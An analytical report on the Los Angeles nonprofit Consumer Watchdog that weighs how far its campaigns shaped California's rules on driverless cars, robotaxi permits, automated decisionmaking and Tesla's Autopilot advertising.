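# Consumer Watchdog's Influence on California AI and Autonomous Vehicle Policy

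## The group, the agencies it lobbies, and how its influence can be tested

Consumer Watchdog is a nonprofit advocacy group in Los Angeles that works on insurance, health care, energy, privacy and technology, mostly in California. It has campaigned on driverless cars since 2012, and later took up artificial intelligence and software that makes decisions about people. Some state decisions in those fields have matched what the group wanted. It is harder to establish whether the group brought them about, because other people often wanted the same things and the fullest accounts of the group's victories are its own.

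### From insurance to driverless cars

Harvey Rosenfield, a lawyer, founded Consumer Watchdog in 1985 as The Network Project. The group became The Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights in 1998 and took its present name in 2008, according to its filing asking the state Department of Insurance to confirm that it could keep claiming legal fees (Consumer Watchdog, 2024).

Those fees come from Proposition 103, a ballot measure that Rosenfield wrote and voters narrowly passed in 1988. It made the state insurance commissioner an elected official and required insurers to get the commissioner's approval before raising car, home and similar rates. It also lets anyone join a rate case as an "intervenor" and challenge the insurer's figures. An intervenor who represents consumers and makes a "substantial contribution" to the decision can recover its costs, usually from the insurer, which passes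 them on to policyholders. Few groups still do this work, and Consumer Watchdog is the intervenor 75% of the time when a rate filing draws one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions* (2024).

Insurance work therefore helps pay for the group's other work. From June 2022 to May 2024, legal and intervenor fees supplied 42% of its funding, grants 35%, individual donors 20% and investments the rest. The group reported no corporate or government grants. Three funders (the Sustainable Markets Foundation, the Schmidt Family Foundation's 11th Hour Project and the Tides Foundation) gave about $1.86 million of the $2.16 million in foundation grants it listed. The list gives the amounts of the grants but not their purposes, so it can't be used to work out what the technology campaigns cost.

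Tax filings show a small organisation with uneven income. ProPublica's *Consumer Watchdog* lists revenue of $3.43 million and expenses of $4.02 million for 2023. Grantable's *Consumer Watchdog* (2026), also drawn from federal filings, lists revenue of $5.89 million and expenses of $5.74 million for 2024. The group's programme income was $3.6 million in 2019 and under $0.8 million in 2022, probably because fee awards arrive long after the work begins. The California Department of Insurance's *Total Compensation Awarded to Intervenor* (2026) records awards to the group of $1.47 million in 2025, nearly all of that year's total, and $322,177 in 2026 up to late August.

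Consumer Watchdog has a sister organisation, Consumer Watchdog Campaign, for legislative and ballot work, which federal tax law restricts for charities. The charity made one $250,000 grant each year from 2020 to 2022, and Grantable lists the Campaign as the recipient. The Campaign's revenue was $26,900 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Watchdog Campaign*.

Three people have led or written much of the group's technology work. Jamie Court, the president and board chair, began as an advocate for homeless people and became known for campaigning for patients' rights in managed-care health plans. John M. Simpson, a former journalist, joined in 2005 and became lead researcher on Inside Google, a project that criticized Google's dominance and handling of personal data. Justin Kloczko, a former newspaper reporter, now covers technology, energy and insurance.

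Consumer Watchdog's driverless-car campaign grew out of its quarrel with Google. In 2012 Court and Simpson wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly about SB 1298, the bill that opened California's roads to autonomous vehicles. By the group's account, they wanted the Assembly to block the bill unless it barred companies from compiling profiles of riders without permission. Their complaint was only about privacy, and the group raised concerns about crashes later. The bill became law in 2012.

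Consumer Watchdog still regularly uses letters of this kind, along with comments on draft rules, complaints to regulators, research reports, lawsuits and frequent press releases. It has no formal members to mobilize, though it counts more than 170,000 email subscribers and social media followers. It relies heavily on press coverage to get officials' attention.

### Who decides what

No single body in California governs AI or driverless cars, so the group has had to take different requests to different places.

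The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test autonomous vehicles and to deploy them commercially. It wrote rules for testing with a human driver in 2014 and for driverless operation in 2018. For years its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, and it acted against only two companies, Pony.AI and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Rules that the DMV finalised on April 28, 2026 added lesser measures, such as cutting a company's fleet or its hours of operation. The DMV also licenses car makers and dealers, and the group's complaints about Tesla concern this power.

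A company needs both a DMV permit and approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to run a robotaxi, a car that carries passengers for hire with no human driver. The CPUC decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The two agencies' decisions can conflict. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise expand to paid service around the clock. Within days, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck, Cruise agreed with the DMV to cut its fleet by 50%. Inside Global Tech, a blog from the law firm Covington, notes that the DMV's 2026 rules do not change the CPUC's requirements.

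The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes and enforces rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy law. It calls software that makes decisions about people automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The main dispute over its ADMT rules was about how much human involvement exempts a decision from them.

The legislature can change the powers of all three bodies by passing a bill, which the governor can veto. In California, an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill by proposing it and working for its passage, a much larger role than registering support. Sponsorship doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law, even when the sponsor is a state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 3048, a 2024 bill to make web browsers offer a universal privacy setting, although the CPPA had co-sponsored it, as Kloczko complained in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating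 Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*.

The attorney general supervises charities and can go to court to protect assets that a nonprofit holds for a charitable purpose. That power applies to few technology companies, but it applied to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

### How a rule is made

Much of what the group wanted from the DMV and the CPPA required rulemaking, in which an agency turns a statute into detailed regulations. Rulemaking provides the best available evidence of who changed what, because state law requires the agency to explain its decisions in writing.

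The DMV's 2026 rules went through every stage of the rulemaking process. The department released an informal draft on August 30, 2024 and held a workshop on it that October. It opened the formal process on April 25, 2025 by publishing a proposed text. An agency publishes an initial statement of reasons with its proposed text, explaining the purpose of each provision, and the public then has at least 45 days to comment. The DMV held a hearing on June 10. It published a revised text in December 2025, which the Assembly paper attributes to public comments, and another in February 2026, each open to further comment. An agency must then write a final statement of reasons that summarises the objections and recommendations it received and, for each, either points to a change or explains why it made none. The Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body, checks the file and approves or rejects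 the regulation.

The DMV's answers to public comments can be specific. Some commenters objected that its definition of a "safety case", a dossier of evidence that a vehicle is safe, demanded more than the industry's, and the DMV rejected the objection. Others worried about confidentiality if outside experts read the dossiers, and the DMV replied that contracts would address this. Readers can see from such a record which arguments worked. A similar record is central to the fight over a liability clause in the DMV's 2017 draft rules.

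Agencies' written answers to comments still leave gaps. An agency doesn't have to respond in writing to comments made before the formal process opens, so a change between the informal draft and the first official text may go unexplained. It can also answer twenty similar comments with one paragraph, which hides whose version persuaded it. And some changes don't come from comments. The DMV added an emergency telephone line and police notices of noncompliance because the legislature had required them in AB 1777, a 2024 law. The Assembly paper traces that law to concerns raised by public safety officials in San Francisco. An advocacy group that had asked the DMV for the same provisions would have gotten them without having had much influence on the decision.

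### Four questions

To separate influence from coincidence, four things need to be known about each campaign:

1. What did the group ask for, and when? The request has to come before the decision and be precise enough to recognise in the result.
2. Did the text or decision then change? If the agency had planned the same thing from the start, there is no change to explain.
3. What reason did the decision-maker give?
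4. Who else asked for the same thing? A request that unions, cities and crash victims also made is weak evidence for the influence of any one of them.

A *credited change* is one attributed at least partly to the group's objections, either by the decision-maker or in the official record. A *matching outcome* is a result the group had asked for, without evidence that its request caused it. The group may well have influenced some matching outcomes, but the record does not show which.

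California's insurance regulators have had to deal with the same problem when awarding fees, because they must decide whether an intervenor made a "substantial contribution". A rule proposed in 2025 would have narrowed the definition of that phrase. In written comments, Consumer Watchdog (2025) objected that the new definition required the commissioner to adopt an intervenor's position before the intervenor could be paid, which in the group's view violated Proposition 103. The objection has some force as a point about causes, because good evidence can improve a decision even when the party that brought it loses. More important here, a party can also get exactly what it asked for without having persuaded anyone.

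### Why the group's own claims run high

The dispute over insurance savings is the best-documented example. Consumer Watchdog (2024) said, in response to insurers who opposed its eligibility for fees, that its rate cases had saved more than $6 billion since 2002. It calculated such totals by subtracting the rate the commissioner approved from the rate the insurer had requested. Michael Soller, a spokesman for the Department of Insurance, told the Los Angeles Times that this left out the department's part in a "three-party negotiation". State staff would probably have argued down many of the requests without Consumer Watchdog.

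The group's comparison of rate filings is better evidence of its influence than the raw total. Between January 2022 and October 2023, by the group's count, insurers got on average 97% of the home-insurance increase they had requested when it stayed out and 62% when it took part. For car insurance, the figures were 98% and 71%. But the group chooses which filings to challenge and has every reason to choose the most inflated, which the department's staff would also have been most likely to cut. The gap is therefore consistent with the group having a substantial effect, but it cannot show how large that effect is.

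Consumer Watchdog makes stronger claims in its press releases, with less evidence. In June 2026 Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara withdrew a set of proposed changes to the fee system, and Consumer Watchdog (2026) announced that he had been "forced" to redo them. The withdrawal did follow the group's opposition, but "forced" is the group's own inference, and the group stood to gain from it. The withdrawal did not settle the larger conflict. By October the group's executive director, Balber (2026), was attacking new department regulations on rate review in *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, saying they shut out public challenges.

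The group claims more influence in some areas than in others. It publishes no annual report, but its 2024 fee filing lists highlights from July 2022 to May 2024. In that list, the group says it "won" reforms to the state medical board and "drove" the passage of a law on gasoline prices. On automated decisions, it says only that it "released" reports and "advocated" for stronger rights, though it does claim to have "sparked" a state investigation into how connected cars track their owners. The list does not mention driverless cars, even though the DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits in that period.

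### What the other records can show

There is less evidence of influence outside rulemaking. An enforcement case shows what an agency alleged and what remedy it obtained, but seldom why the agency began investigating. An advocacy group may have complained about something the agency was already investigating. Dates help a little, because a complaint filed after an investigation began cannot have started it.

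Bill records list the sponsors, supporters and opponents, and include each version of the text. A veto message adds the governor's stated reason, which may not be the full one. Lobbying disclosures show how much companies and groups spent and which bills or agencies they tried to influence. Industry totals show the scale of spending, but if a bill fails after heavy spending against it, that does not prove the spending caused the failure.

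Reporters and officials sometimes know what happened in private, so their judgments are valuable, but they often have a stake in the matter or rely on a source who does. Lara's office has accused Consumer Watchdog of defending its own "piggy bank". John Garamendi, who served twice as insurance commissioner, told the Los Angeles Times that the group was "a big pain, but that's their job". Both men had dealt with the group as insurance commissioner, and their remarks are not evidence of its influence on driverless car policy.

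Private lobbying is the largest gap in the public record. Disclosure forms do not show what a lobbyist told a governor's aide, or which sentence an agency dropped after a meeting. Consumer Watchdog does much of its work in the open, so its requests are easy to find and date, while a company that wins a change in a closed meeting may leave only a line in a spending report. Public records therefore tend to overstate the importance of open campaigners relative to industry. They can also understate the group's influence, because they omit provisions that officials never proposed for fear of a public fight.

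## Rulemaking records: driverless cars and automated decisions

Consumer Watchdog's best-documented success in this field came in November 2017, when the DMV deleted a clause about who is responsible when a driverless car crashes. In its written explanation, the DMV attributed the deletion to objections that the group had made. Several other organisations had made the same objections, including some that rarely agree with Consumer Watchdog.

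### The 2017 liability clause

In March 2017 the DMV proposed rules for selling driverless cars and putting them into service. Section 228.28 made the manufacturer of a highly or fully automated car responsible for its safe operation whenever it was within its "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds and conditions it was built to handle. In October the DMV added a condition that the manufacturer would be responsible only if the owner had maintained the car to the manufacturer's specifications, and if any modifications that affected its self-driving technology also met them. *Updates to California DMV’s Proposed Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Regulations May Empower Innovation* (2017), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, compares the two versions.

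General Motors had suggested the idea on April 24, when its policy director, Paul Hemmersbaugh, wrote to the DMV proposing a similar condition. GM's wording was somewhat harsher on owners because any modification made without the manufacturer's consent would have released the company.

Consumer Watchdog (2017) objected on October 25, the last day for comments, arguing that the DMV had no power to settle questions of liability, which belonged to the courts. It also argued that the manufacturer would write the maintenance standard and owners would then have to prove they had met it. The group did not yet know where the wording had come from. It linked the wording to GM in its November 14 letter, *DMV Overreached* (2017), to the DMV's director and the state transportation secretary.

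In the letter's example, mud splashes onto a sensor, the car fails to detect oncoming traffic, and the manufacturer blames the owner for not cleaning the sensor quickly enough. In a second version, faulty software alone causes the crash, but the manufacturer still blames the mud. The second version showed a real drafting fault, because the clause did not require the poor maintenance to have caused the crash. The letter ended with a threat of a legal challenge. It also criticized Hemmersbaugh's move to GM from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, but offered no evidence that he had used his old contacts improperly.

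The DMV deleted the whole section on November 30. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2017) says that "many comments" had recommended the deletion because existing law already provides principles for deciding fault. DMV spokeswoman Jessica Gonzalez also said the change followed a review of comments, according to the Associated Press' *California regulators nix rules limiting carmaker liability* (2017). GM said it was "pleased" to have been part of the process. Consumer Watchdog announced that the DMV had heeded its warning.

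That announcement acknowledged that the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents trial lawyers, and two insurers' associations had taken the same position as the group. Gizmodo's *California DMV Ditches Rule to Limit Liability for Self-Driving Car Manufacturers* reports that Armand Feliciano, of the Association of California Insurance Companies, had warned that slightly under-inflated tires or a late oil change could let a carmaker escape liability. Both industries had money at stake, because trial lawyers sue manufacturers and an owner's insurer is more likely to pay if the manufacturer isn't liable.

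California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) lists objections to the October clause from the trial lawyers, two insurance groups, the Center for Auto Safety, Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety, and even Volkswagen, which said it could not guarantee that drivers would obey traffic laws. It does not list one from Consumer Watchdog, although the group's October comments plainly objected to the clause. The DMV probably left it out while hurriedly summarising similar comments, but as a result the official record never links the clause's deletion to the group by name.

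The DMV may have taken its reasoning from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. Waymo had asked the DMV to delete a companion clause on manufacturers' responsibility for driverless cars during testing, because tort law already had "well-established principles to establish fault and apportion liability". The DMV deleted both clauses on the same day, reasoning in both cases that existing law has "well-established principles that assist in determining fault and apportioning liability". Consumer Watchdog had also argued that existing tort law should apply, but the DMV's wording is much closer to Waymo's.

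Some manufacturers had good reason to want the section deleted. The deletion removed GM's exception, but it also removed the March sentence that made manufacturers responsible. One unnamed commenter had asked for the deletion in the spring, arguing that the section would restrict how companies could sell or operate their cars. The deletion left liability to the courts, as Consumer Watchdog had asked, but did not establish a rule that carmakers must pay when their software fails.

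The deletion still counts as a credited change because the group objected in time, the text changed, and the DMV justified the change with an argument the group had made. But the group shares the credit with at least five others. Its most distinctive contribution was publicising GM's part in the wording, which it did after the comment period had closed. The publicity may have made the clause embarrassing to keep, though the DMV did not mention it when explaining the deletion.

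### What the DMV refused in 2018

The group lost its larger argument that driverless cars should stay off the road until enforceable safety standards existed. An early DMV draft, from December 2015, would have ruled out cars without a human driver, but the March 2017 proposal reversed that. *California is Warming Up to Self-Driving Cars Without a Human Driver*, a news article reposted by Consumer Watchdog, reports that NHTSA had said a computer could count as a car's driver and that Texas and Arizona were attracting companies with lighter rules. The DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, told reporters, "I don't want to say we're comfortable", and said the department would rely on manufacturers to certify that their cars were ready.

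Consumer Watchdog thought this left nobody regulating self-driving software. Federal rules covered equipment such as brakes and airbags, but no federal standard covered the software. The group wanted California to write its own standard before issuing the deployment rules.

The DMV gave specific reasons for refusing. One commenter, whom its record does not name, said that anchoring California's policy to federal policies "that don't even exist" could not protect the public. The group's October comments used almost the same wording. The DMV replied that manufacturers had to certify compliance with existing federal standards and with traffic law, describe their test methods, and declare themselves satisfied that the cars were safe. Other commenters asked for performance benchmarks checked by a third party. The DMV said that this would require it "to assume the role of NHTSA", and that nobody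 had explained how to set the benchmarks.

The DMV's point about expertise was reasonable in 2018, when no regulator had an agreed test for driving software. But it did not address Consumer Watchdog's complaint that NHTSA wasn't performing the role either.

The California DMV answered only one October comment under Consumer Watchdog's name, and it concerned city consent. Under the March draft, companies had to coordinate driverless tests with local authorities, but the October draft required only written notice. John Simpson asked that cities be able to refuse the tests. Los Angeles, San Jose, Oakland and San Francisco made a similar request, and the DMV told them all that state law puts the decision with the department. The DMV also set aside an attached report by Harvey Rosenfield because it was dated June 2017 and so could not have been about text published in October.

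The DMV also refused a commenter's request that companies file at least a year of results from tests with a human backup driver before testing without one. It called the period arbitrary, since one company might drive a few miles in a year and another hundreds of thousands. Another commenter asked for quarterly "disengagement reports", which record each time a test car's self-driving system fails or a driver has to take over for safety. The DMV kept them annual. It also rejected manufacturers' calls to abolish them, saying that the reports helped the department and the public understand the technology's limits.

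Consumer Watchdog welcomed the 2018 rules' standard form for disengagement reports and their ban on advertising that exaggerates what a car can do. Both were already in the DMV's October text when the group praised them, so that praise did not lead the DMV to add them.

The DMV's rules were approved on February 26, 2018, and the department's director called them "a major step forward for autonomous technology", as Said reported in *California Green-Lights Cars Without Drivers* (2018). They took effect that April.

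### The 2026 rules: more testing, different data, heavy trucks

The DMV's next full revision, in April 2026, moved towards some of the positions it had rejected in 2018. A company must now start with a safety driver in the car, move to driverless testing, and only then apply to deploy. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Counting miles instead of months addresses the DMV's objection to the one-year proposal.

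The 50,000-mile minimum for light vehicles is low for established companies and will mostly affect newcomers. Waymo drove 3,346,709 test miles in California in the 2025 reporting year, according to figures Consumer Watchdog compiled from DMV reports, so the minimum is about 1.5% of that total. The requirement also falls well short of the group's position in 2017, when it defended the existing rule that a licensed driver sit behind a wheel and pedals during tests. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can order a company to put a driver back in its cars, but only in response to a problem.

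On reporting, Consumer Watchdog lost the disengagement reports it had used every year to argue that driverless cars could not really drive themselves. When companies filed vague reports for 2017, the DMV made them supply more detail, and Consumer Watchdog said the eight supplements confirmed its own analysis. The group still published comparisons for 2025, in which Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Zoox 60,682.

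The DMV dropped the reports in December 2025, partway through the rulemaking (California DMV, *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*). Companies must instead report system failures that make a test driver take over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that "stakeholders" had advocated the switch, and that the old reports mixed real faults with routine or precautionary interventions. GM and the trade group TechNet had made much the same criticism in 2017, but the DMV turned them down.

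The DMV's reasoning has some merit. A cautious company whose drivers take over early will look worse on disengagements than a careless one, and easy roads will make any company look better. The gap between Nuro's 646 miles and Zoox's 60,682 probably reflects where and how the cars drove as much as which was safer. But with the change, outsiders lose a series of figures going back a decade.

The new rules do cover incidents that the old reports missed. Companies must report each "immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it, and must say whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. This applies to commercial fleets as well as test cars. Consumer Watchdog had complained in 2023 that nobody had to report such stoppages. San Francisco's transport agencies had asked for the same data months earlier and supported their request with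 a log of incidents. SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) shows that one of these agencies was still lobbying the DMV while the DMV wrote the new rules. The reporting requirement matches Consumer Watchdog's complaint, but the city has a stronger claim to have influenced it.

The 2026 rules also ended the ban on driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) argued that California was the only state with an explicit prohibition, while companies were already testing heavy trucks in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. The governor had vetoed AB 2286, a 2024 bill to keep human operators in such trucks. Consumer Watchdog's record on trucks is not one of simple opposition, since in October 2017 it asked the DMV to begin work immediately on rules for testing driverless trucks. Those rules came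 more than eight years later and allow the trucks to run with nobody on board.

Industry's influence is easier to trace in this rulemaking. In its rulemaking document, the California DMV credits "the autonomous vehicle industry" with changes to the definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants. It also says it dropped a requirement to list every route a heavy truck would use because commenters found it burdensome. These changes are mostly technical, but the DMV names whose objections it accepted, which it never did for Consumer Watchdog in 2017.

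### The 2023 robotaxi vote and the safety claim

The group had less success at the CPUC. On August 4, 2023, Kloczko (2023) wrote to the commissioners asking them not to let Waymo and Cruise run paid driverless service throughout San Francisco at any hour. He cited more than 240 incidents that the city had reported that year, in which cars stopped abruptly, blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency crews. He asked the commission, before it voted on expansion, to require companies to report such incidents. He also demanded that Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, recuse himself, as Reynolds had done in a Cruise vote the year before. On August 10 the commission approved the expansion 3–1, with Reynolds voting in the majority.

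The commission's reasons were largely procedural. In 2020 it had set its conditions for driverless service, chiefly a DMV permit and a plan for protecting passengers. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's request, found that the company had met them. San Francisco had filed a formal protest describing 92 unplanned stops reported through 911 calls in seven months of 2022, most of them involving Cruise. Commission staff treated the protest as an ordinary response because, they ruled, it tried to reopen the 2020 decision and relied on policy objections, and the process allowed neither. The resolution acknowledged the problems with first responders and left them to a future rulemaking.

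Kloczko's two-page letter was unlikely to stop the approval when the city's detailed protest could not. Consumer Watchdog had not filed by the February 1 deadline for protests and responses. By then, 39 supporters of Cruise had, including the National Federation of the Blind and the United Spinal Association, which saw driverless cars as a way for disabled people to get around. Kloczko's letter added pressure but little evidence, because its main figures came from the city.

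One of those figures has not held up. Kloczko quoted a city estimate that Waymo's cars had been in injury collisions at 1.3 times the national rate for human drivers. This was a poor comparison even in 2023, because the national average includes highways and rural roads, where there are fewer collisions per mile than on San Francisco's streets. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that Waymo has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The later figure covers far more driving and uses a better-matched comparison, so the group's warning about injuries from Waymo's cars was wrong, or at least is wrong now.

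Later events better support Consumer Watchdog's warning about cars that block roads and confuse emergency crews. During a San Francisco power cut on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly paper. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo told Fortune that nobody was hurt. Injury statistics do not capture this kind of failure, since a fleet with very few crashes can still delay a fire engine.

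### Automated decisions at the privacy agency

The CPPA's rules on automated decisions became narrower with each draft. A version from late 2023 covered any software that used personal information to make a decision or "facilitate" a human's decision. The formal proposal of November 2024 covered only technology that replaced human decisionmaking or "substantially" facilitated it, meaning that the output was a key factor in the human's decision. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the definition to technology that replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. The board adopted that version 5–0 on July 24, 2025.

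Suppose an algorithm ranks warehouse workers by productivity, and a manager signs off on dismissing those at the bottom. The 2024 proposal would have covered this decision because the ranking was a key factor. Workers would have been entitled to notice and an explanation, and in some cases could have opted out. The final rules don't apply if there is human involvement, which requires that the manager know how to interpret the ranking, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A manager who approves the list unread doesn't meet that test, so the rules still apply. A manager who looks through the files but follows the ranking every time probably does meet it, and the workers then lose their rights under the rules. A worker would struggle to tell which had happened.

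The list of covered decisions shrank as well. The 2024 proposal included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries. The final rules cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. The agency also took behavioural advertising out of the ADMT rules, along with the profiling of people at work and in public places.

Business groups had argued that the earlier definition would cover ordinary office software and went beyond what the privacy statute authorised. They also objected to the cost. The agency's own assessment had put the direct cost of the full package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, at about $3.5 billion in the first year. Governor Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 to warn of unintended consequences and harm to the state's technology industry. Unions and privacy groups replied that companies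 could now avoid the rules by putting a person at the end of the process. The test for human involvement makes the crudest form of avoidance harder, but at least at first, companies will judge for themselves whether they pass it.

Consumer Watchdog said it wanted stronger rights over automated decisions, but the agency weakened them. The agency removed insurance from the rules, a particular loss for the group because insurance is its oldest field.

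## Complaints about companies: Tesla, Cruise and OpenAI

Consumer Watchdog has also asked regulators to act against particular companies under existing laws. Its longest campaign of this kind was against Tesla's advertising. The DMV later brought a similar case and won. However, it opened its investigation three years after the group's first formal complaint, and it did not mention the group in either of its announcements of the outcome.

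### The rule against calling a car self-driving

Rule 228.28 bars manufacturers from advertising a car as autonomous unless it meets the state's definition, which starts at Level 3 on a scale published by the Society of Automotive Engineers. The rule's number previously belonged to the liability clause that the DMV deleted in 2017. A Level 3 car can drive itself in some conditions without a person watching the road. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, is Level 2, which means it can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to pay attention throughout.

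The DMV's draft of the rule, published on September 30, 2016, named "self-driving", "automated" and "auto-pilot" as terms that could make an advertisement misleading. The department wrote in its *Invitation to Pre-Notice Public Discussions on Proposed Regulations* (2016) that it shared concerns "raised by NHTSA and other entities" about drivers becoming complacent. Consumer Watchdog may have been one of those entities, since consumer groups had given the DMV their views at workshops early that year. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, may have been another, because it had argued in July that Tesla should stop using the name "Autopilot", as Baker reported in *California To Tesla* (2016). A driver using Autopilot had also died in a crash that May. Simpson told Baker that the draft was "exactly what's required".

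On November 23 Consumer Watchdog asked the DMV to take the advertising clause out of the package of driverless-car rules and enact it immediately. Simpson argued that the clause was straightforward, that the full package would probably take at least a year, and that people were being killed in the meantime. The request was sensible because most of the package concerned cars that nobody could buy yet, while Tesla was already selling Autopilot. The DMV kept the package together, and the clause did not take effect until April 2018.

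The DMV apparently dropped the list of suspect terms. Tesla later said the DMV had decided against prohibiting "self-driving" and similar language, according to Automotive News Europe's *Tesla says California implicitly approved the 'Autopilot' name* (2023). Consumer Watchdog therefore supported a rule the DMV had already drafted, and failed to get faster action, the one change it is known to have requested.

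### Two complaints and a three-year wait

Consumer Watchdog tried to use the rule almost as soon as it took effect. On May 23, 2018, it joined the Center for Auto Safety, a national advocacy group, in complaining to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising nationally. A week later the two groups complained to the DMV.

Center for Auto Safety's *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements* (2018), the complaint to the DMV, argues that Tesla's advertising led reasonable buyers to think its Level 2 cars were "autonomous", a word California reserves for Level 3 and above. The complaint quotes the headline "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars" from Tesla's website, and a video whose opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". The two groups also objected to the name Autopilot because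 Tesla's customers have none of the extensive training that airline pilots get in using an autopilot.

Part of the complaint concerned Tesla's claim that the US government had found Autopilot to reduce crash rates by as much as 40%. NHTSA, the agency whose data Tesla was using, said in May 2018 that it had not assessed the system's effectiveness. The figure compared cars that had Autopilot installed with cars that didn't, so it could not show whether drivers crashed less while using it.

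The groups complained again on July 25, 2019, to the DMV's incoming director, Steve Gordon, with a copy to the governor's chief of staff. Center for Auto Safety's *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing* (2019) says that neither the DMV nor the FTC had acted on the first request, and that another driver had since died. It also gave better evidence that the name "Autopilot" itself misled people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about Level 2 systems and found that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for any other name it tested.

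The DMV confirmed in May 2021 that it had Tesla "under review". Fox Business' *California DMV reviewing whether Tesla violated state regulations with 'full self-driving' claims* describes the regulation at issue, which is the advertising rule that the 2018 complaint invoked. The DMV did not say what had prompted the review.

By then the DMV had many possible reasons to review Tesla's claims. The Los Angeles Times' *DMV probing whether Tesla violates state regulations with self-driving claims* (2021) mentions several deaths, more than 20 open federal investigations, and a Munich court ruling of July 2020 that Tesla had misled German consumers. Drivers were posting videos of themselves in the back seat while the car drove, and the highway patrol had just arrested a man for doing this on the Bay Bridge. Tesla had also begun letting selected customers try its more ambitious Full Self-Driving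 software on city streets. The article does not mention Consumer Watchdog. Another report on the review, *California regulator reviews Tesla's full self-driving claims*, mentions criticism from "consumer groups and experts" without naming any.

Two US senators, Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked the FTC to investigate Tesla's marketing that August. Their letter, posted on Blumenthal's website, cites the joint complaints by Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety. Blumenthal told Roll Call (2021) that the agency had repeatedly been asked to act. The letter is good evidence that the complaints reached lawmakers and were still useful to them three years later. It cannot have prompted the DMV's investigation, which was already under way.

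### How closely the DMV's case matched

The DMV filed charges against Tesla on July 28, 2022. The charges covered the product names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and a passage on Tesla's website telling owners to "get in and tell your car where to go", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022). According to the passage, if the owner gave no destination, the car would check the owner's calendar and choose one.

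Most of the advertisements in the DMV's case were newer than those in the 2018 complaint, because the department concentrated on marketing from May 2021 on. Its reasoning was much the same as the groups'. Both contrasted Tesla's language with the limits of a Level 2 system, and both considered the product names misleading in themselves. The groups had pointed out in 2019 that Tesla put its warnings about driver supervision in small type under large headlines. The DMV went further, arguing that a disclaimer that contradicts a misleading label does not cure it.

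The legal basis for the case had widened by the time of the hearing. According to *Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads* (Agraz, 2025), the DMV's trial brief relied on general laws against false advertising and on a 2022 statute on naming driver-assistance features, which legislators had passed partly because of Tesla's branding. The advertising rule at the centre of the 2018 complaint therefore probably mattered less. The DMV planned to call two witnesses, its own investigator and a legal expert on automation, neither from the groups that had complained.

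The case took more than three years. The DMV amended its charges in November 2023, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, and a judge refused to dismiss them in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the administrative law judge proposed a decision against Tesla that November. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. The judge found that "Autopilot" was ambiguous but that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead. The judge also criticized marketing copy suggesting that only "legal reasons" kept a person in the driver's seat, the same claim the groups had quoted in 2018.

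The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. On December 16 the DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Customers got no money back because the case had not established how much they had lost.

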